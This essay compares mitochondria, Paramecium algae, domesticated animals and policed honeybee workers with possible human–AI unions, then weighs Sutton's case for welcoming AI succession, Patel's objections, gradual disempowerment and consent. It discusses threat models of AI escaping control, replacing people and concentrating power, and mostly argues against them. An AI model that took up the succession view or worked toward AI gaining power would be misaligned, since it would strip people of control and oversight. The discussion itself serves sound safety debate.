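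### Mitochondria: a partner that lost most of its genes

Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that probably had a few thousand genes. Human mitochondria have 37. Thirteen encode proteins, and the other 24 produce RNA molecules that help build those proteins. Human mitochondria use more than a thousand kinds of protein, so genes in the cell nucleus encode about 99 percent of them. The cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondria, which then import them.

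Some of the bacterium's genes disappeared, because a bacterium inside another cell no longer has to find food or build a protective wall. Others moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks down, a fragment of its DNA may end up in one of the cell's chromosomes, usually without any effect. Occasionally a gene on the fragment works in its new place and gains a short tag that directs its protein back to the mitochondria. The cell then has two working copies, so a mutation that destroys the copy in the mitochondria does no harm. Once that copy is lost, the mitochondria depend on the nucleus for the protein.

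Whether this amounts to slavery is debatable. Mitochondria cannot leave, and the cell breaks down damaged ones and reuses their materials. But the lineage has lasted for well over a billion years and lives in nearly every animal, plant and fungus. The nucleus that controls the mitochondria also contains many genes from the bacterium that became mitochondria, so it is partly descended from that bacterium. Biologists cannot determine whether the bacterium gained from the union, because no free-living mitochondria remain for comparison.

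### An alga that can still live alone

Biologists can make that comparison in a younger partnership. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled freshwater organism, carries hundreds of green algae inside it. The algae supply sugar and oxygen, and the host supplies nitrogen. The host receives an estimated 57 percent of the carbon the algae capture, according to *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*. Both partners can still live separately.

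In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (2016), Lowe, Minter and colleagues grew hosts and their algae together and apart, at light levels from darkness to bright light. In the dark, hosts with algae died faster than they multiplied. At intermediate light, they did no better than hosts without algae. In the brightest light, they grew 2.1 times as fast as hosts without algae when food was plentiful, and 5.0 times as fast when it was scarce.

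Free-living algae became more numerous as the light increased, while those inside hosts were most numerous in dim light and declined in bright light. Hosts probably limit the number of algae in bright light because each one produces more sugar and the host needs fewer. The light itself could not explain the decline, since free-living algae thrived in it. At every light level, algae also photosynthesized less efficiently inside hosts, as they would if the host restricted their nitrogen, although the researchers could not measure the flow of nutrients directly.

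Some algae escaped and lived freely, but only in dim light, where the host gained nothing from them. Lowe and colleagues found no condition in which both partners benefited, and concluded that exploitation by the host can hold a partnership together. According to *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis*, *Paramecium* also digests some of its algae all the time, even in the light and with other food available, and digests more when it is starving.

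The laboratory experiments left out dangers that might make living inside a host worthwhile for the algae. Lowe and colleagues mention predators and parasites, and certain viruses kill these algae only when they are outside the host. An alga that multiplies faster alone in a clean flask might not do so in a pond. Jenkins (2024) argues more broadly, in *Mutualism on the edge*, that such a partnership stays stable only if processes in the cell curb the selfish interests of both partners.

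A host can control its partner and still come to depend on it. Minter, Lowe and colleagues found signs that the *Paramecium* host is more likely than the alga to evolve dependence on the partnership. Similarly, a person could have full control of an AI assistant, including the ability to delete it at any time, and gradually become unable to manage without it.

A similar experiment could also test whether an AI system exploits its users, which Hu-Bolz and Stovold's simulation could not show. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive an AI assistant or go without one, then compare the two groups' health, income and ability to solve problems unaided. The answer might depend on circumstances, as it did for *Paramecium*, so researchers would need to run trials in several settings.

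### Who governs the union?

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* uses the mitochondrion as a warning. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that joined an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium, and the archaeon's lineage gave rise to the nucleus. Rainey infers that the lineage that starts a union need not end up controlling it. Selection on a human–AI composite would depend on how well the whole reproduced, regardless of which part had built the other. Even though people invented AI, they could therefore become essential but subordinate parts of the composite, as mitochondria are in the cell.

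Rainey is right that inventing AI guarantees people nothing, but the complex cell is a weak precedent for an inventor losing control, because nobody knows which microbe started the union. If the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, the lineage that started the union ended up in control. The example supports Rainey only if the bacterium invaded the archaeon.

The division of labour also differs. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the 2025 essay, people would provide reproduction, whereas in a cell the nucleus coordinates it. People who still decided when and with whom to have children would keep a power that mitochondria lack. People would resemble mitochondria much more closely if they bore the children but AI made those decisions.

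The comparison works better for how dependence develops. A mitochondrial gene could disappear safely only after a working copy existed in the nucleus. Similarly, drivers stopped learning to read maps after navigation systems could do it for them. But a mitochondrion can't recover a lost gene, while a driver's children can learn map-reading from a book in a few weeks. The loss of a skill becomes hard to reverse only if the books, the teachers and the reasons to learn disappear too.

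### Domesticated animals: controlled breeding and smaller brains

Farmers and cattle remained separate lineages during domestication rather than merging, but farmers decide which cattle breed. With artificial insemination, a single bull can father many thousands of calves, while most bulls father none.

Domesticated animals usually have smaller brains than their wild relatives. Ana Balcarcel and her colleagues compared 317 domestic cattle from 71 breeds with aurochs, the wild cattle that died out in 1627. According to The Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021), dairy cows' brains were on average 30.6 percent smaller than those of aurochs. The reduction was about half as large in fighting cattle, which are bred for aggression and have less contact with people. Balcarcel connects the difference to how closely people handle each breed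 and how strongly they select for tameness. The breeds also differ in other ways, so the pattern does not show what caused the reduction.

The change can start quickly. Researchers bred one line of red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, from birds with little fear of people and another from fearful birds. BrainFacts' *Domesticating chickens shrunk their brains* (2021) reports that after ten generations, the less fearful birds had smaller brains for their body size. Ten human generations would take about 300 years.

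Returning to the wild doesn't necessarily restore a domesticated animal's ancestral brain size. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* compared 92 skulls of wild boars and pigs. Domestic pigs had brains 18 percent smaller than those of wild boars, whereas earlier estimates were 30 to 40 percent. Pigs that had gone wild in Australia had even smaller brains than domestic pigs, probably because food and water were scarce.

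A smaller brain does not prove lower intelligence. Live Science's *Cat brains are shrinking, and it's all humans' fault* makes this point about house cats, whose skulls have shrunk over about 10,000 years. *Comparative cytoarchitectural and proteomic analysis of the primary motor cortex*, a study of pigs and wild boars, notes that brain weight does not directly indicate how densely nerve cells are packed.

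Some researchers think humans domesticated themselves by favouring less aggressive companions and mates. The evidence from brains is mixed. *Body Cognition and Self-Domestication in Human Evolution* notes that recent humans have smaller skull capacities than earlier populations, but their bodies have shrunk too, so their brains seem to have become larger relative to their bodies. Domestication particularly shrinks the parts of the brain involved in fear and aggression, and several of these are relatively larger in humans than in living apes. Brain size would therefore be a poor way to detect any domesticating effect of AI, and changes in it would take centuries to measure.

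### Great numbers and poor lives

Domesticated animals have been very successful, measured by total weight. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, humans 0.06 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. Livestock therefore make up about 60 percent of the world's mammals by weight, and wild species about 4 percent. Domestic poultry outweigh wild birds by about three to one.

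Bar-On and colleagues also estimate that the total weight of mammals is now about four times what it was before humans drove many large species to extinction. This comparison is much less certain than the present-day figures. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that many people who repeat the comparison ignore how little anyone knows about the earlier population.

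These figures don't measure how well the animals live. Many dairy farms separate a calf from its mother within a day or so of birth. Farmers commonly slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks old, although a chicken can live for several years. An AI system that kept the human population large would not necessarily give people good lives, even if biologists counted the species as a success.

Domesticated animals also stay numerous only while they remain useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s. Tractors and trucks then took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million remained. People who compare human life under AI to that of a well-kept animal therefore need to explain what AI would keep humans for.

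### Who is breeding whom?

Rainey's account of AI-run companies that favour compliant staff comes closest to treating people as domesticated animals. But breeders domesticate animals by choosing which ones become parents, whereas these companies choose employees.

Breeders estimate how far a trait will change in one generation by multiplying the chosen parents' average difference from the population average by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences. Suppose a score for compliance has a heritability of 0.2. If only people who averaged 10 points above the population average could have children, the next generation would score 2 points higher. If companies hired those people but they had as many children as anyone else, the score would not change. If higher pay led them to have slightly more children, so that the average parent scored 1 point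 above the population average, the score would rise by 0.2 points per generation, or 2 points in about 300 years.

Training could change behaviour far sooner, but each generation would need training again. A dating app that uses AI to suggest partners could influence who has children together, though people it matches badly can still have children with somebody else. Both methods give a company far less control than a farmer has over a herd.

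At present humans breed AI, as Boudry argues when he calls it domesticated. In one respect, companies have more control over AI than a cattle breeder has over a herd, because they can alter a model directly instead of waiting for a useful variant to be born.

Breeders can still become dependent on what they breed. Hunters who took up farming controlled their crops and herds, but their descendants became too numerous to go back to hunting. A society could likewise keep full control over the copying of AI and still become unable to feed itself or run its hospitals without AI. Its people would then have lost independent survival but kept their reproductive autonomy. The reverse is true of a hardy breed of sheep that could live in the wild but whose breeding a farmer controls.

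### Sterile workers: what relatedness can't explain

A worker honeybee spends her life raising the queen's offspring and almost never has her own. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour this. A gene for helping can spread if the number of extra offspring a relative has because of the help, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the number the helper loses. In a colony, the relative is the queen and the helper is the worker.

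Relatedness among worker bees depends on how many males the queen mated with. Two workers with the same mother have a relatedness of 0.25 through her. A shared father adds 0.5, because male bees develop from unfertilized eggs and pass all their genes to every daughter. The total is 0.75 if the queen mated once. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so about one in ten pairs of her workers share a father, and the average relatedness between workers is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3.

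Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into sons. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate what share of workers would do so if nothing stopped them. A worker that lays eggs replaces some of the colony's other males with her own sons, but she stops working, so the colony raises fewer offspring. As more workers lay, each one's sons make up a smaller share of the males, and losing another worker harms the colony more. In a large colony, the gain and loss balance when the share of egg-layers is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the relatedness among workers. A similar calculation gives the share of female larvae that would develop into queens if they could determine their own caste.

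| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness among workers | Predicted share of workers that lay eggs | Predicted share of female larvae that become queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 40% |
| 10 (honeybee) | 0.3 | 54% | 56% |

In honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs, and about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. Predictions based on relatedness alone are hundreds or thousands of times higher.

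Coercion explains much of the difference. Workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which biologists call policing. Adult workers also control the larvae's food, and larvae in ordinary cells get too little to become queens. In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't control their development by rationing food. Up to 20 percent of the females become queens, close to the proportion predicted when the mother queen has mated once, and the workers kill the surplus.

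Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, tested the explanation by comparing nine wasp species and the honeybee. In species where colony members killed worker-laid eggs more effectively, a smaller proportion of workers laid eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also report that when a honeybee colony loses its queen and policing stops, about 40 percent of the workers lay eggs, fairly close to the predicted 54 percent.

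The striking difference between colonies with and without a queen may not be due to policing alone, because a queen's death has other effects. Her chemical signals disappear, and a colony that cannot replace her will soon die out, so its workers have less reason to keep working. The comparison across species avoids that problem, but ten species is a small sample.

Relatedness still affects worker reproduction. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Relatedness can also favour policing, in which workers remove each other's eggs. If the queen mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons but only 0.15 to another worker's sons, so removing the other worker's eggs helps her pass on more of her genes. If the queen mated once, a worker's relatedness to another worker's sons is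 0.375 and this advantage disappears. Workers in some species with single-mated queens police anyway, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports evidence that policing is also favoured because it makes the colony more efficient.

Ratnieks's laboratory at the University of Sussex denies that the workers are slaves. A worker who cannot reproduce still passes on copies of her genes by raising the queen's offspring. In 2008, William Hughes and colleagues concluded that these societies evolved from ancestors whose queens mated with one male. Close kinship probably came first, and coercion later made the workers' sacrifice more extreme.

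### When obedience looks like harmony

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, show that policing can remove the incentive to act selfishly. If other workers will eat nearly all her eggs, a worker leaves more copies of her genes by working than by laying, so natural selection favours workers that don't try to lay. The paper suggests that this conclusion probably applies to other societies too.

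The example of worker bees may apply to people under AI supervision. Heylighen and Campbell noted that officials can't watch everybody, but an AI system could check every call in a call centre. If staff followed the approved script in 99.9 percent of calls, managers might conclude that staff agreed with it. Turning off the monitoring for a month, as in the bee example, would test that conclusion. If 40 percent of staff then abandoned the script, fear of detection would have produced much of the compliance. Unlike bees, employees can adjust to monitoring within days, with no genetic change.

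Coercion also favours individuals that evade it. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker cells develop into dwarf queens despite their small food supply. These dwarfs make up 86 percent of the queens reared but only 22 percent of those that head colonies. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen. Open disobedience can therefore be very rare even when there is a good deal of hidden resistance.

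The kinship half of the explanation does not apply to AI. A person's relatedness to an AI system is zero, so by Hamilton's rule no benefit to the AI, however large, could by itself favour a gene for having fewer children to serve it. People might still serve an AI system because it paid them, helped their families or punished refusal. They would then be worse off than worker bees in one respect, because they could lose their own descendants without gaining any through relatives.

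Turchin thought ants were a poor model for human integration for a different reason. An ant society, he wrote, "does not bring brains into contact", since ants have almost nothing to bring into contact. He underestimated what insects can do together. A honeybee swarm, for example, chooses a new nest site by having scouts dance for the sites they have found until enough scouts favour one. But his idea of bringing brains into contact is useful for distinguishing between ways of organizing people. A program that directs each warehouse worker to the next location coordinates their movements without letting them share ideas, whereas a network through which thousands of researchers criticize one another's work brings their minds into contact, even if an AI system runs it.

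### How far each comparison fits

| Question | Mitochondria | Domesticated animals | Worker honeybees | People and AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls reproduction? | Mainly the cell, through genes in the nucleus | The breeder | The queen and the other workers | People control their own, and mostly also AI's |
| Can the part leave? | No | Sometimes, as when pigs or cats go wild | Only to join another colony | Usually, though some jobs require AI |
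| Can it survive alone? | No | Many can, but some breeds cannot | Not for long | Yes without AI, but few could without other technology |
| Does descent align their interests? | Partly: both pass to the same offspring, but only through the mother | No | Partly: relatedness is about 0.3 | No |
| How long did the change take? | Unknown, but it began well over a billion years ago | Thousands of years, with some changes within ten generations | Millions of years | Only a few years so far |

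The mitochondrion, a partner in an egalitarian union, best fits a future in which parents pass AI to their children, or in which AI lineages and human families come to reproduce in step. Today's assistants are more like the algae in *Paramecium*, because either partner can still do without the other. They would resemble the algae more closely if each assistant passed from parent to child, as most of the algae pass to the daughter cells when their host divides.

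Domestication describes the present position of AI well, but it would describe the position of people only if an AI system, or an institution that relied on one, decided who could have children. Worker insects are a better model for people in companies and states that use AI to monitor behaviour, although these people are not sterile and can have families outside the organization. Neither of these models, nor mitochondria, fits the scenario in which self-reproducing AI replaces people. The aurochs might fit, since hunting and the loss of its habitat to farms wiped it out while its domesticated descendants multiplied.

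All three comparisons also leave out law. A cow has no court that can order a farmer to treat her differently, and the bees that police a colony do so because it spreads their own genes. An employee can ask a judge who doesn't work for the company to enforce a contract. This protection would be much weaker if the court relied on the same AI system as the employer.

Bargaining power depends on being able to withhold something as a group. A cell can't live without mitochondria, but it can destroy any single one, so no mitochondrion gains power from the group being essential. Individual human workers are similarly replaceable, which is why they form unions. Together they can strike, and they can negotiate limits on AI before they come to depend on it. Their position would weaken if AI could do the work without them, much as the position of horses weakened when tractors could do theirs.

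Unlike the bacteria that lost genes as they evolved into mitochondria, people can also foresee what they might lose and take precautions. A hospital can require its doctors to make some diagnoses without AI so that they keep the skill, and a government can maintain paper records in case its systems fail. Such precautions cost money every year and bring no visible return until something goes wrong, so a hospital under pressure to cut costs may drop them even if everyone there understands the danger.

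## Is the loss of autonomy good, bad or neither?

Precautions against dependence on AI are worth taking only if people would otherwise lose something that matters. Writers on transitions disagree about whether they would. Turchin would welcome closer integration under certain conditions, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks people should be proud to produce their successors. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat replacement by AI as a disaster to prevent.

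### Turchin's conditions

Turchin rejected both individualism and totalitarianism. He thought individualism, which treats society as a way for people to coexist and get more for themselves, gave life no higher meaning. Totalitarianism, in his view, met a real need to belong by erasing the differences between people. He also thought each led to the other, because people without a common purpose are drawn to a total state, and people raised in one want only to be left alone. He wanted people to integrate deliberately while keeping their creative freedom, and he wanted no level of control to be final.

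The best argument for these conditions is that people make mistakes. Nobody can know in advance which way of organizing humanity is right. People can correct a bad choice if they can still criticize their society and replace whatever controls it, but not if it has shaped them so that they can't want anything else.

But Turchin valued freedom largely because he thought creativity drives evolution. He expected totalitarian states to decay because they destroy their source of new ideas. If machines could supply the ideas, a state could suppress its citizens' creativity and still flourish. To object to such a state, one would have to value freedom for the sake of the people who have it, and Turchin's argument gives no reason to value it that way.

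### From a law of evolution to a duty

Turchin accepted that science can't determine what goals people should have. It can only predict what will happen if they do something, or what they must do to get a certain result. He borrowed a comparison with train timetables, which don't help a traveller who doesn't know where to go. He concluded that choosing the highest goal takes an act of will.

He nevertheless reached a highest goal, roughly as follows:

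1. Evolution follows a general "plan", towards more complex organization.
2. Ethical teachings that conflict with the plan can't succeed in the long run.
3. People want something of themselves to survive death, and science gives them no reason to believe in an immortal soul.
4. They can satisfy that wish only through a constructive contribution to evolution, which is therefore the highest good.

The wish in the third step is the act of will, so the conclusion applies only to people who have that wish. To this extent Turchin respected his own limit, and he said that no logic could force the conclusion on anybody else. But he also wrote that a person without the wish will not fulfil the "human function", and that people should cast aside traditional values that conflict with the highest good as ruthlessly as they suppress animal instincts. These judgments apply to everyone, including people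 who never made the choice, and a description of how evolution proceeds can't show that those people are wrong.

The factual steps in Turchin's argument also have problems. He claimed that only constructive contributions last, but the hunters who killed the last known pair of great auks in 1844 permanently changed the future of life. He also described ant society as both absolutely stable and a blind alley, so by his own account something can last without contributing to further evolution.

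### What the biologists' reassurance covers

Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author, said in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's 2025 announcement that a union of humans and AI would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He said that many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organization. Rainey and Hochberg wrote almost the same thing in their essay, but with "undesirable" instead of "threatening".

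"Anomalous" is a description, while "undesirable" is a value judgment. The claim that the change need not be undesirable is modest and seems right, since a loss of autonomy in evolution doesn't by itself show that anything bad happened. Complexity and stability don't show that anything good happened either. Mullins's *The Next Evolutionary Individual* closes by suggesting that the challenge may be to shape the transformation rather than resist it, but the history of cells gives no reason to follow that advice.

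Writing alone in the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) was gloomier. He wrote that people today "would likely be horrified" by such a union, though visiting aliens might marvel at it. People inside the union would have little awareness of ever having been autonomous. He feared that humans would become the subordinate partner, so his account of what selection could produce is not an endorsement.

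These three perspectives should not carry equal weight. The aliens would lose nothing, and the people inside might be content only because the union had shaped what they wanted. Turchin had the same worry about a perfectly stable, happy society.

### Sutton's case for welcoming succession

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed present-day humans. He reasoned that no government or organization can decide for humanity as a whole, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

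That argument concerns only what will happen, but Sutton also gave reasons for welcoming it. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building a mind would be a great success. He also described a change from replication to design. Parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, whereas designers who understand it can alter it in different ways and at different speeds. He considers designed beings one of four great stages of the universe, along with stars, planets and life. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

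The view is strongest as an objection to favouritism. Few parents think it is a tragedy that their children will one day run the world. If AI systems could have rich lives of their own, insisting that humans stay in charge because they were here first would look like the "entitlement" that Sutton criticizes.

Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but did not share the comfort Sutton took in it. He said people would be right to worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis, even though Nazis were human, so regarding AI as kin doesn't make succession safe. He added that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a sensible person would have wanted to know which kind was coming before agreeing to it. Patel also pointed out that parents try to give their children good values without planning their lives for them.

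Sutton asked whether there are any values that everybody shares, but he agreed that teaching general principles made sense. He added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument. If nobody can decide for humanity, then nobody can refuse succession on its behalf, and a few companies could bring it about against most people's wishes. Sutton could reply that a central authority would also impose its choices, and he does prefer decentralized cooperation. But decentralization alone doesn't protect people who object to the outcome.

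Sutton expects that future AI systems may not replicate at all, because AI systems will design other AI systems. That would not necessarily remove the danger that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry described, because Lewontin's conditions still hold if a system designs successors that resemble it and some designs lead to more successors than others. Steels also uses the word "inevitable" when he says, in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement, that AI development will draw on the power of evolution. He and his colleagues conclude that people must keep control of AI reproduction, so someone can think a development inevitable without welcoming it.

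### Losing influence without a takeover

Müller and his colleagues worried about AI that escapes human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post on the argument, says the systems serve human interests mostly because people are useful to them.

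Workers in the United States have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Shops sell coffee that people like because people have money to spend, which most of them have because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work better or more cheaply, people would earn less from it, and businesses would have less reason to serve them. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. A person needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, so human skills might decline before AI could replace them.

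Changes in one system would make the others harder to correct. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a say, and companies could use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Culture might also drift. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, praises its point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. That constraint would disappear if human labour became obsolete.

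Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute. If an economy grew twentyfold while people's share of spending fell from 70 to 7 percent, people would spend twice as much as before and might feel richer. But if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy twentyfold, people's money would buy only a tenth as much of either as before.

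In the relative case, people might keep their reproductive and behavioural autonomy and still be able to survive without AI, but they would lose influence over the larger system. Without that influence, they might be unable to protect what they had kept. The comparisons with cells and bees don't capture this loss, because cells never had a say in collective decisions.

### Replies to gradual disempowerment

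While discussing succession with Patel, Sutton said that most people already have almost no influence over who controls states or atom bombs. This amounts to a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. It is true of individuals, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what people can do together, such as going on strike.

Retired people are a harder case. They do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are careful not to offend them, so usefulness isn't the only source of influence. A defender of the paper could say that pensioners depend on a state that still needs workers, and that those workers expect to retire one day. Oil-rich countries provide a better test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing labour. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, while many other oil states are autocracies. Its history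 suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens' labour, but people may have to build them before that happens.

Kulveit and colleagues say that keeping AI systems obedient would not be enough. In the warehouse example, a perfectly obedient program would still replace the workers if the owner told it to maximize profit, and the owner might have to give that instruction to stay in business.

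*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption common to these scenarios, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. AI companies need customers, electricity and public order, and mass unemployment could threaten all three. Defenders of these scenarios could answer that AI companies might eventually trade mostly with one another, and that a social breakdown severe enough to stop AI would itself be a bad outcome.

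David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared people's position with that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. So property and connections may not protect people, even if nobody sets out to dispossess them. A group's loss of power can also be good, since few people today want the aristocracy back in charge. But the aristocracy's power passed to other people, whose lives improved, and it is much less clear who would benefit if power passed to AI systems.

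Kulveit and colleagues offer proposals for slowing or averting the process, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

### From fitness to welfare, and from survival to value

On Rainey's account of selection, the success of bodies and complex cells doesn't show that their parts benefited, though optimists often cite it as if it did. He wrote that selection on a union would favour traits useful to the whole "irrespective of negative consequences for the lower-level units". If the members of one kind of human–AI union are content and raise two children per couple, while the members of another are miserable and raise three, the miserable kind will spread. Similarly, livestock are extremely numerous but often live badly.

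Hochberg's point about stability has a different weakness. It draws only on unions that lasted, so we can't tell from it how often giving up autonomy turned out well, even for the whole. Survival is also a poor guide to value, since slavery lasted for thousands of years and the rabies virus survives very well.

Even a pattern without exceptions would not create a duty to continue it. For most of history, a large share of children died before they grew up, and nobody thinks parents had a duty to keep it that way. The pattern is also uncertain as a prediction about societies. Carmel predicts that societies will control their members more as a transition progresses, but *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* warns against accepting this prediction too easily.

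### Consent and the right to leave

As far as anyone knows, the cells in a body have no experiences, plans or opinions, so nothing goes badly for the cells between an embryo's fingers when they die. People can suffer, object, and have plans that a larger system interrupts. A change that wouldn't wrong a cell can therefore wrong a person, even if a biologist would describe both changes in the same terms.

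Consent also explains why losing autonomy is not always bad for a person. A monk and a prisoner may both follow a fixed timetable, eat what they are given and have no children. The monk chose this life and can leave, so most people think only the prisoner's treatment needs to be justified. Turchin and his colleagues recognized the importance of choice. In Principia Cybernetica Web's account of the super-being, integration "can only be free", and free will must remain an "inviolable foundation". But they didn't explain what would protect people who stayed out.

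A right to leave would add a continuing check, because consent given once may rest on bad information. If many people left a human–AI union, that would be evidence that it was harming them, and the risk of losing members could restrain those in charge, as it might restrain Stewart's village chief. But people would have to be able to use the right, and someone who had forgotten how to manage without AI, or who could find work only inside the union, could not. Children born into the union would never have consented to it, so they would need a real chance to learn about other ways of living.

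Individual consent is not enough to answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because in their scenario nobody chooses the final result, even if each customer freely chooses the cheaper service and each manager the better program. People who wanted to avoid that result would need to decide together, through laws or treaties, before they lost the influence to do so.

### Facts and values

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can study whether governments treat citizens worse when they depend less on citizens' work, and whether people who rely on AI can still do without it. They can also test whether AI designs that produce more successors spread as Darwinian populations do. If institutions that no longer needed people still served them just as well, the gradual disempowerment argument would be much weaker.

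Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Sutton and Szathmáry could agree that AI will replace people by 2100, yet one could be proud and the other horrified. Turchin's highest good gives weight to the growth of complex organization, and someone who cares only about how lives go for those living them has no reason to accept it. No experiment can show whether people's freedom still matters once it stops being useful.

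Many of these judgments depend partly on whether AI systems have experiences, which is not known. If they do, they may be able to benefit from succession, and Sutton's objection to treating them as slaves is a serious one. If they don't, a world they inherited might contain complex machinery but nobody who could enjoy it.
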